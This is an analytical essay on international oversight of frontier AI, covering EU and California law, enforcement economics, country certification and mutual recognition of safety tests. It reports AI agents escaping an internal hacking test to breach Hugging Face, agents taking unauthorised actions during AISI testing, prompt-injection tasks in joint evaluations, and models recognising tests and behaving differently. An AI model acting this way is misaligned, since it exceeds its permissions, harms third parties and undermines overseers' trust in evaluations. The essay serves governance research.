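The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on two OpenAI models, according to Tech Policy Press. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributes the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before release.

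The doubt is justified for the internal model, because the hacking test looks like the kind of pre-release work that the Act excludes. The exception for testing in real-world conditions probably does not change this. The Act uses that phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned for the agents to leave.

The other model may already have been released. OpenAI put its GPT-5.6 models on general release on 9 July, days before the breach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. If the other model was one of these and Europeans could use it, OpenAI had a duty to manage its risks and report serious incidents, even though the breach happened during an internal test.

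OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, and Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that it was reportable. They warn that future incidents may not be. An identical break-in by agents running entirely on an unreleased model would be much harder to bring under the Act, although the damage to the victim would be the same.

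### Duties that begin with training

California's SB 53, by contrast, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's compute threshold, whether or not anyone can buy the model. Later training counts towards the total, as Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) explains, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

The law also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, and the company must send the state regular summaries of those assessments. But some duties still depend on sales or release. The heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the public report on a new model is due only when the company releases the model. Huxiu finds the same pattern in Illinois, where the law mentions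 development but ties the main disclosures to deployment.

SB 53 applied to OpenAI's internal research model whether or not it was on the market, and the company had to consider the risks of using it. It is less clear that California could have demanded a report on the breach, because the state's definition of a critical incident mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The breach might still qualify under the state's rule on models that deceive their developers. A legislator who copied California's test for which models are covered, without widening its definition of an incident, could still miss a similar breach.

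A training trigger suits California because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. If Norway passed the same law, it would have no frontier developer to apply it to. Such laws depend more on where a company is located than on where it sells, which helps the few governments with a frontier developer on their territory.

### Duties that begin with foreseeable harm

A country without developers could instead regulate anyone who might cause serious harm inside its borders. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of an expert meeting held while the British government was preparing legislation. It suggests that the bill should cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. The government would rely on credible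 assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and act directly in an emergency.

Lawyers call this effects-based jurisdiction. American courts have applied it to foreign cartels since 1945. In a 2017 competition case about the chip maker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the EU may act against conduct abroad that foreseeably has an immediate and substantial effect in the EU.

The Hugging Face breach shows why this approach is attractive. The targets of escaped agents included European websites, and a law based on harm could apply without anyone establishing which model was on sale where. Foreseeability would be difficult, because a company that tests hacking agents can foresee that one might escape but can hardly predict that it will attack a server in Manchester.

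The approach could also cover too much. Almost any frontier model could harm almost any country, so 190 governments might each claim the right to regulate the same laboratory. Caputo and colleagues try to limit this by giving foreign regulators the main role and reserving direct action for emergencies. That works when the developer's home country has a reliable regulator.

A state's right to legislate for a company abroad does not include a right to search the company's offices or seize its money there. Competition authorities can enforce their rules against foreign cartels because the members usually sell goods or own property in the authorities' territory, but an AI developer might have no sales or property there.

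### When compliance pays

A simple calculation shows why the size of a market matters. Let P be the profit a developer expects from a bloc and C the cost of complying with its safety rules. Let q be the chance that the regulator sanctions a company that ignores the rules, and F the fine. Suppose a sanctioned company pays the fine and also loses its profit in the bloc. The developer has three choices:

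- If it complies, it earns P − C.
- If it leaves the market, it earns nothing.
- If it stays and ignores the rules, it can expect P − q × (F + P).

For a developer that cares only about profit, complying is better than leaving when C is less than P, and better than ignoring the rules when C is less than q × (F + P). The developer will comply when both conditions hold.

The numbers in the table are invented, and amounts are in millions of euros. The fine of 600 is the maximum under the AI Act for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

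| Case | P | C | q | F | Comply | Leave | Ignore the rules | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large market, active regulator** | 2,000 | 100 | 10% | 600 | 1,900 | 0 | 1,740 | Comply |
| **Large market, weak regulator** | 2,000 | 100 | 3% | 600 | 1,900 | 0 | 1,922 | Ignore the rules |
| **Small market with its own rules** | 50 | 100 | 10% | 600 | −50 | 0 | −15 | Leave |
| **Small market with a large bloc's rules** | 50 | 2 | 10% | 600 | 48 | 0 | −15 | Comply |

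A small market does better using a major bloc's rules because developers have already paid for most of the work of complying with them. This is a reason to join the bloc's regime, but a small country could get much of the same benefit by copying the rules without joining.

In the first case, losing the market matters more to the company than the fine. If the regulator could only fine the company, the expected penalty would be 10% of 600 million, or 60 million, which is less than the cost of complying. The fine would have to exceed 1 billion to make up for the regulator's lack of power over sales.

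California's SB 53 has this weakness. Its penalties go up to $1 million per violation, and it does not let the state take a model off the market. It covers more unreleased models than the AI Act clearly does, but its sanctions are much weaker. It can probably still change behaviour where compliance takes little extra work, since large developers already do most of what it requires.

The EU has stronger sanctions, including the fines and market withdrawals that Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists among the AI Office's powers, but it may struggle to use them. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, and the Commission's leaders were undecided about stricter regulation because it could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) counted about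 33 models above the EU's compute threshold in mid-2025, although the drafters of the Code expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at a time.

But the AI Office has begun to use its powers. In August it requested information on developers' security measures, outside evaluations and monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

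Companies do not act only on this calculation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code about a year before the AI Office could fine anyone. They may have wanted legal certainty, a good reputation or influence over later rules. Such motives matter most for well-known companies that already take safety fairly seriously, and regulators also have to plan for other companies.

### What happens when there is no profit to lose

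If a developer sells nothing in the bloc, P is zero, and the first condition cannot be met if compliance costs anything. The company stays out, and threatening to remove its model from the market has no effect. The company may not be breaking any rule under the AI Act.

A law based on harm would still apply to the company, but the regulator would need assets it could seize. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected online. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview says it has no customers or offices in the EU, and it has refused to accept the authorities' jurisdiction. The authorities have struggled to collect the fines, despite a clear law and several findings of infringement.

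The EU often has more leverage over the developer of an unreleased model than over Clearview, because the developer may earn billions in the bloc from other models. The EU could make safe conduct across the whole company a condition of selling any frontier model in Europe. The relevant P would then be the company's entire European profit, even if the dangerous model is never released. The Code already does a little of this. As Soder and Prović explain, it asks signatories to make someone responsible for risk and to give their safety teams enough resources, which affects more than one product.

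Such a rule would separate the duty from the sale of a particular model, but enforcing it would still depend on market access. It would have no effect on a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

### Levers that do not depend on sales

**Liability** can reach some companies that fines cannot. American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, but many will enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a victim. A hospital in Lyon that lost money to an escaped AI agent might therefore recover it from a developer with no assets in France. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but only if it is placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by an unreleased model would probably have to prove negligence under ordinary national law. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability provisions for AI. But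 compensation comes only after the harm, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns.

**Criminal law** applies to people whether or not they sell anything. Huxiu observes that a person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a series of crimes. But hacking offences usually require intent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Governments could make it a crime to run dangerous tests recklessly. To prosecute an executive who is abroad, they would normally need the other country to treat the same conduct as a crime and agree to extradite them.

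Governments can use **control of chips and data centres** before a model exists. A government can require a data centre on its territory to report very large training runs, or to stop one, wherever the developer plans to sell the model. Governments can also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, but few countries have this option. The United States can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips, and the Netherlands licenses exports by ASML, whose machines chip makers need for the most advanced processors. A country that only rents computing power from abroad has neither kind of control.

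Safety conditions in **procurement** depend on a sale, but because the government is the customer, it can set them without a regulator or a new offence. It can refuse to buy from a developer that will not let outsiders test its internal models. This puts more of the developer's profit at stake, though a small country's ministries and hospitals would have little influence unless several governments set the same conditions.

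### Joining the safety regime without joining the market

After Britain voted to leave the EU, the remaining governments declared in April 2017 that the single market's four freedoms (free movement of goods, services, capital and people) are indivisible. They ruled out sector-by-sector participation.

Members of the EU single market open industries in which their own companies may lose customers, in return for access to industries in which they may gain them. An outsider that joined only the sectors where it was strong would get the gains without the losses. Its companies might also undercut their competitors if they did not have to follow EU rules on matters like subsidies or working conditions. Members would then have a reason to ask for selective terms themselves, or to leave.

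The EU has made an exception to this for Northern Ireland, which has free access to the single market for goods and follows the relevant EU rules, but does not take part in the free movement of workers or services. The exception exists to avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland, so other countries can hardly expect the same.

It is also doubtful that the argument applies to AI safety. A country that accepted the EU's safety duties and asked only for incident reports and test results in return would take on costs without gaining easier access to the EU market, so no European company would lose a sale to it. The EU could still object that its members pay for the AI Office's work, or that an outsider might leak a developer's secrets.

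Several countries outside the EU already take part in its safety and security schemes, on very different terms.

| Scheme | Participant | What the participant gets | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Aviation Safety Agency** | Switzerland | A seat on the agency's board, and a share in its certification | EU aviation safety law; agency decisions apply in Switzerland; a budget contribution; no vote |
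| **Schengen area** | Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein | Open borders and access to a shared police database | New Schengen laws without a vote; refusing one can end the agreement |
| **Europol, the EU's police agency** | United States | Liaison officers in The Hague and exchange of intelligence | Rules on handling data; no vote |
| **Early Warning and Response System for health threats** | United Kingdom | Possible access during a particular health threat | The EU decides each time |

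Switzerland's position in aviation is the closest parallel to putting a country under the AI Office, because a European agency can make decisions that take effect on Swiss territory. But this arrangement comes from an agreement that also opened the European aviation market to Swiss airlines. That agreement belongs to a 1999 package of seven, which includes one on the free movement of people, and if either side ends any of them, all seven lapse. The example therefore supports the view that the EU ties safety obligations to market access.

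Schengen is separate from the single market but carries its own obligations. When the EU tightened its gun laws, Switzerland had to follow or risk losing its place in Schengen. Opponents forced a referendum, and in May 2019 almost 64% of voters accepted the new rules.

The arrangements for police intelligence and health warnings require much less. The United States works with Europol without having adopted EU criminal law, and Britain does not have to follow EU health law to receive warnings in an emergency. In return, neither country has a say in how the schemes develop, and Britain cannot count on access.

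For frontier AI, sharing information without sharing a market looks realistic. Article 78 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement protects it. Making orders binding abroad is harder. For the AI Office's decisions to apply in another country, the EU would probably insist that the country adopt the AI Act and accept some court's interpretation of it. That arrangement would be close to the EEA model of separate but parallel institutions.

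### Tying safety to trade on purpose

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, make the strongest argument against separation. They want governments to use access to markets to enforce minimum safety standards around the world. A new body, the International AI Organization, would certify countries instead of companies or models. The plan has five steps:

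1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises developers. A country without the staff can ask the new organisation to monitor companies for it.
3. The organisation checks each country's rules and supervision, and certifies those that meet the standards.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.
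5. After a transition period, the organisation makes these trade restrictions a condition of certification.

The last step addresses a familiar problem with sanctions, which is that every government would like the others to bear the cost. Under this plan, a government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its own certificate. Governments would therefore have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the restrictions, rather than to enforce them.

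Certifying countries also solves much of the problem of unreleased models. To keep its certificate, a country would have to supervise all civilian frontier development on its territory, including models that nobody outside the laboratory can use. A country that failed to do so would risk the profit from all its trade in AI and in products made with it, even if the unsupervised model was never released.

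National regulators would still deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues expect this to reassure governments that do not want foreign inspectors inside their leading laboratories. They also suggest starting with a small group of countries if a global agreement takes too long.

### Lessons from aviation, shipping and finance

The plan borrows from three international bodies that set standards for governments. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but leaves sanctions to individual states. The United States issues its own ratings, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's aviation regulator. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. This is a good precedent for certifying a country,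 because a government improved its oversight to recover market access.

Shipping is a weaker example. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets safety standards, and the country where a ship is registered has to enforce them. Owners can register ships in countries with lenient regulators, so ports inspect foreign ships and detain the unsafe ones. The IMO's list of countries whose seafarer training meets its standards is the closest equivalent to a certificate for a country, but most of the pressure on shipowners comes from inspections of individual ships.

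In finance, the Financial Action Task Force evaluates countries' laws against money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. It is not based on a treaty, but banks are more suspicious of customers from listed countries, which makes ordinary business slower and more expensive. Pakistan passed several new laws while on the "grey list" between 2018 and 2022.

The body has been more cautious with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put Russia on either of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

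### Where certification would be hardest

Systems that tie market access to safety certification have worked best when a large market put pressure on a country that needed access to it. In frontier AI, the countries whose acceptance matters most are the ones with the most capable models. If the United States refused certification, the other participants would have to give up many of the best models. They also buy most of their advanced chips from American companies, and Washington could retaliate. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes how it already cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

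Customs officers would have trouble enforcing the import ban. A manufacturer might use an uncertified model to design a car part or write the software for a washing machine, and nothing in the finished product would reveal it. Importers would have to collect declarations from every supplier, many of whom might not know which models their own contractors used. A ban this wide would also have to comply with WTO law.

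Certification also treats every company in a country alike. A careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its government failed an audit. Reckless developers could keep selling abroad as long as their government passed, and even a regulator with an excellent reputation can approve an unsafe product, as the American aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX.

The plan leaves out AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues exclude it because they expect arms control to be slower. But a government could move its most dangerous project into that category and keep its certificate.

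A narrower ban, covering only online access to frontier models and the chips that train them, would be easier to enforce because a small number of companies supply both. Most of those companies are American, so the ban would be much more effective if the United States were part of the scheme.

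## Whether one government can rely on another's safety tests

Every way of sharing oversight, including certifying whole countries, would be worth little if governments did not trust each other's tests. If Norway joins the EU's regime, it will have to act on evaluations that the AI Office has run or commissioned. Mutual recognition depends on such trust by definition. Even a government that has agreed only to a common minimum must decide whether to believe a foreign warning about a dangerous model.

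If AISI told the AI Office that a new model could break into a power company's network, officials in Brussels would first ask how AISI tested it, because small differences in method can change the result. In April 2026 AISI found that a preview version of Claude Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step network attack, which no earlier model had done. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. If 30% is its true success rate, a team that tried once would have a 70% chance of missing the capability, and a team that tried three times would still miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Two competent institutes could therefore report opposite findings just because one made fewer attempts.

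The AI Office would also want access to the same version of the model so that it could check the result. Without access, outsiders can only judge the documents. For example, a Norwegian centre at the research institute Simula compared Anthropic's published safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to evaluate the models.

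Both governments need competent staff, one to run the test and the other to judge its quality. Running a test well includes containing the model. TNW reports that in August AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. The two governments also need a secure way to share secrets, because a report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else design one.

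### What the institutes have agreed

The UK and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024. The UK's AISI announced that the two countries' institutes planned to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. The institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 together before its release. But such a memorandum normally records intentions, so the UK had no legal claim when the White House reportedly asked American developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI. The memorandum's practical value now depends largely on what the White House permits.

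Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership in October 2026. Their statement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, has three parts:

- They will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".
- They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the two countries with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, for sensitive reports.
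- They will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and test methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Of these agreements, this one comes closest to mutual recognition, but the two governments want to recognise security practices, which is different from accepting each other's test results. The standards also have not been written yet.

Norway, which is still waiting for the AI Act, signed a statement with Britain on 12 November 2026. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* lists these as "potential areas" and states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU would also work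 with partners such as Canada and the UK on model evaluation, according to Mondaq.

None of these governments has taken on a duty to accept a foreign test result. If AISI found a dangerous capability, it would tell the Canadian or Norwegian government voluntarily.

The wider network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out the word "safety", but the United States remains a member. Its standards agency, NIST, announced the network's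 findings on automated tests in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement in those findings. For instance, members agree that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Members also think a standard report template could help, which supports Christoph's proposal, but they could not agree on how flexible it should be.

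The network completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full abilities. Standardising these is sensible, given how much the number of attempts matters. The guidance makes recommendations, mainly to independent evaluators, and no member has to follow them.

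### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. For the second, in February 2025, institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models' safeguards held in different languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

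The July 2025 exercise is the most relevant to today's risks, because it tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. The UK led one on cyberattacks, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Singapore's strand, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

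Some tasks in Singapore's strand were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent had to ignore the instruction and still do the job. In a third group, a careless agent could cause harm by accident, for example by posting a message that contained a password. The tools were simulated.

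The institutes used two more models to judge whether each agent had behaved safely. Human annotators then made their own judgements, which let the institutes check those of the models.

| Model | Role | What the institutes measured | Lowest to highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (larger, closed weights) | Agent | Tasks handled safely | 33% to 57% |
| **B** (smaller, open weights) | Agent | Tasks handled safely | 14% to 35% |
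| **C** (larger, closed weights) | Judge | Verdicts that differed from the human's | 15% to 36% |
| **D** (smaller, open weights) | Judge | Verdicts that differed from the human's | 23% to 41% |

On average, model A handled about 46% of tasks safely and model B about 23%. These figures measure competence as well as safety, because an agent that refused a harmless task failed it. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

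The results are also imprecise. Each figure for one model in one language comes from a single run, and with 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. If a law required agents to pass half of such tasks, a regulator could not tell from one run whether one that scored 46% really fell short.

The disagreements between automated judges and humans are more worrying, because the judges were mostly too lenient. For instance, they passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. A government that relied on an automated judge would therefore usually think a model safer than a human reviewer would. The judges disagreed with humans most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya may not be able to rely on a result that is good enough for Britain.

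Singapore's strand could not show how closely separate national teams agree when they test the same model independently, because Singapore ran the main test for everyone on its own software and wrote the guide that the annotators followed. Even with a common guide, annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same behaviour. For example, they disagreed about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues do not report how often annotators disagreed.

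Other teams did vary the set-up. France used a different model and prompt for the judges. South Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that not every difference in set-up matters.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports on all three exercises to record whether each institute had helped design the tests and whether it had run the models. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the reports do not record it running a model in any of the three. Nor do they record Canada, a wealthy country, running one, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. It is unclear from the reports whether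 either country wanted a larger role.

Some members have learned to design tasks and judge a model's behaviour but have not shown that they could repeat the test. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. The published evidence on joint testing therefore ends with models from 2025, which are much less capable than current models.

### What a foreign result can support

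A government should accept a foreign finding that a model is dangerous more readily than a finding that it is safe. If AISI shows that a model can complete an attack, other governments mainly need to check that the demonstration was genuine. If it reports that the model could not, the result may reflect too few attempts, a lenient judge or a poor set-up. Recognition agreements for medicines mostly save work on products that have passed, but for frontier models a pass is the harder result to trust.

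The foreign government should also send full transcripts of what the model did, not just a score. Officials elsewhere could then have their staff judge a random sample, which requires no access to the model and little computing power. Australia, Japan and South Korea did something similar in the agent exercise when they checked Singapore's verdicts on the English tasks. Such checks would catch bad scoring but not a test that was too easy.

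### Four levels of cooperation

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the AI Office and AISI to decide how closely to work together on each task. In **collaboration**, staff from both institutions solve a problem together. In **coordination**, each institution adapts its work to the other's to avoid duplication and keep results compatible. In **communication**, they share information without expecting each other to change anything, and in **separation**, each works alone. The table gives the paper's main suggestions for testing and incidents.

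| | Collaboration | Coordination | Communication | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Running tests** | Joint tests of released models | Agree on who tests which systems | Share test tools | Tests that need secret information or special access to a model |
| **Interpreting results** | Recognise each other's results | Meet regularly to discuss results | Share interpretations | Interpret results twice if the method is uncertain |
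| **Incidents** | A common register | Matching definitions and reporting standards | Pass on reports received at home | Highly sensitive cases, such as security breaches at AI companies |
| **Risk thresholds** | Joint research on how to set them | Matching methods of measurement | Share methods and research | Each side sets its own limits |

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend collaboration when little of the information is sensitive, and separation when secrecy matters, when the burdens of cooperation would outweigh its benefits, or when the two sides have different priorities. Their table omits enforcement because AISI has no enforcement powers.

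The framework is useful because it lets two governments start with the easy tasks without settling the hard ones. However, it limits recognition, because recognising results is a form of collaboration, which suits information that is not very sensitive. The tests that matter most for frontier safety, such as whether an unreleased model can help build a biological weapon, belong under separation. Recognition would then mainly cover released models, which the AI Office could often test for itself, and not the cases where a second test is hardest to arrange.

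Thurnherr and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that institutes coordinate the less sensitive parts of secret tests. They also think AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office. For example, AISI might explain how it measures whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but keep the test questions and answers secret.

Governments need a similar compromise for incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was a sensitive security breach, so under this scheme each government might have handled it alone, even though the danger crossed borders. Governments could instead share the warning at once and withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed the fault.

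Governments have the most reason to set safety thresholds separately, because they can agree on what a model did and still disagree about how much risk to accept. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion, that common safety thresholds are best left to a group of like-minded countries.

AISI depends on developers' consent, which also limits what it can pass on. A developer might show AISI less if it expected its results to reach a regulator. The AI Office could promise not to use AISI's findings as evidence for a fine, but it could hardly promise to ignore a dangerous model.

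### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, the Financial Times reported. This was apparently the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW. After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, but it did not have the new version.

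AISI could not fully make up for this after the launch. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5.1 can see how well its safeguards work, but those safeguards would block many tests of what the model could do without them.

Anthropic did not explain its decision. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for it, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report. The suspicion became more plausible after Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked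 both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

In October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also states that the American request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is probably right, but *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed even the reversal when Reuters asked.

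People who follow AISI drew different lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals and called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may regard foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a loss for safety in general because he thinks AISI has more capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory.

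Mythos 5.1 may be an exception, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month. But even if the reversal holds, the episode shows that AISI can lose access quickly and without doing anything wrong. Other governments could not have relied on British tests of a model that AISI did not have. A British law could require a developer to submit any model it sells in the UK, but it would not override an American export ban.

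### Secrecy, staffing and models that recognise a test

If AISI cannot test a model, Britain might rely on American results. Some of those come from a classified process, so Washington could share its conclusion but withhold the evidence. Five Eyes channels make such sharing easier for Britain, Canada and Australia. The network's other members, including the EU, France and Japan, are outside the alliance and would need separate arrangements.

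Secret evidence is of limited use to a regulator. If the AI Office restricted a model because of a classified American test, the developer could challenge the order in court and ask to see the evidence. The AI Office might then have to repeat the test in a form it could disclose. It could still use the American warning to decide which model to examine first.

That examination would require staff, and the AI Office's safety unit is small. AISI's staffing problem is turnover. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has worked with the British and EU governments on testing, said that British officials had several times left for jobs at OpenAI in the middle of joint work. This is one contractor's impression, but it points to a difficulty for recognition, because a foreign regulator that trusted AISI's biology team would need to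 know whether the same people were still there six months later.

Most governments are further behind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, reviewed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The review used only public information, so it may have missed undisclosed government work. A country without evaluators can't check another country's test results, so it would have to trust or ignore them.

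A more basic problem is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. In the agent exercise, one model carried out a task to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, then remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for model A and five for model B. These are small numbers out of 156 tasks, and unrealistic tools explain many of the cases, but the count includes only those in which the model revealed what it had noticed.

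Agreement between governments does not necessarily confirm a test result. If a model behaves well because it recognises a particular test, ten institutes that run that test will all get the same misleading result.

### Outside evaluators and shared tools

One response is to put independent evaluators inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that third parties verify whether developers keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The evaluators could examine models before anyone outside the company has them. They could also watch how a model behaves in ordinary internal use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Several governments could then read the same report.

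Those governments would still have to trust the evaluators, who have a reason to be lenient when the company they are testing chooses and pays them. Nationality could matter too, since export controls like those of June 2026 could shut out a British evaluator, even one working in San Francisco. Embedded evaluators would do more to help governments recognise each other's tests if governments accredited the evaluators jointly and at least some of their reports went directly to regulators abroad.

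Shared test tools are cheaper and already exist. AISI has published a collection of evaluations that anyone can run, and Singapore used its Moonshot software for the joint exercises. When two governments use the same software, they can trace a disagreement to a particular setting or scoring rule. But developers can also study a public test, and a model may score well because it saw the questions in training. According to AISI, Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each government could keep some of its own questions private, which would also make it harder for a model to recognise every test.

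Adan and colleagues recommend changing how the network divides the work, so that every participant in a joint test has direct access to the model and leads at least one part. They base this partly on twelve African evaluation projects, in which only the two teams that controlled both the design and the computing resources were highly independent. The finding is partly circular, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. But that ability is what matters to a government deciding whether to rely on a foreign result. Under their proposal, Kenya could run its own fraud tasks and compare the results with Singapore's, which would give the network a direct measure of how closely two national teams agree.

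## Whether shared oversight can work without the United States and China

The network of institutes that ran those joint tests does not include China, and the United States did not take part in the latest test. Companies in these two countries build most of the world's frontier models, so other governments need to know how much oversight they could carry out without either country.

Some officials and scholars think a large market is enough to make shared oversight work without the United States and China, because a developer that wants European customers must follow European rules wherever it trains its models. Others answer that only the government of the country where a company builds a model can send inspectors into the laboratory or stop the work. The two groups often have different functions of oversight in mind, since the EU can stop the sale of a model in Europe but cannot stop a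 training run in Texas.

### What a large market can do

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies sometimes apply an EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple did this in 2023, when it switched new iPhones worldwide to the USB-C port that the EU was about to require. Governments may also copy an EU rule into their own law, as many did with data protection.

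Bradford expects the effect when the market is large, its regulator is capable, its politicians want strict rules, the people those rules protect cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies cannot easily make one version of a product for the EU and another for everyone else.

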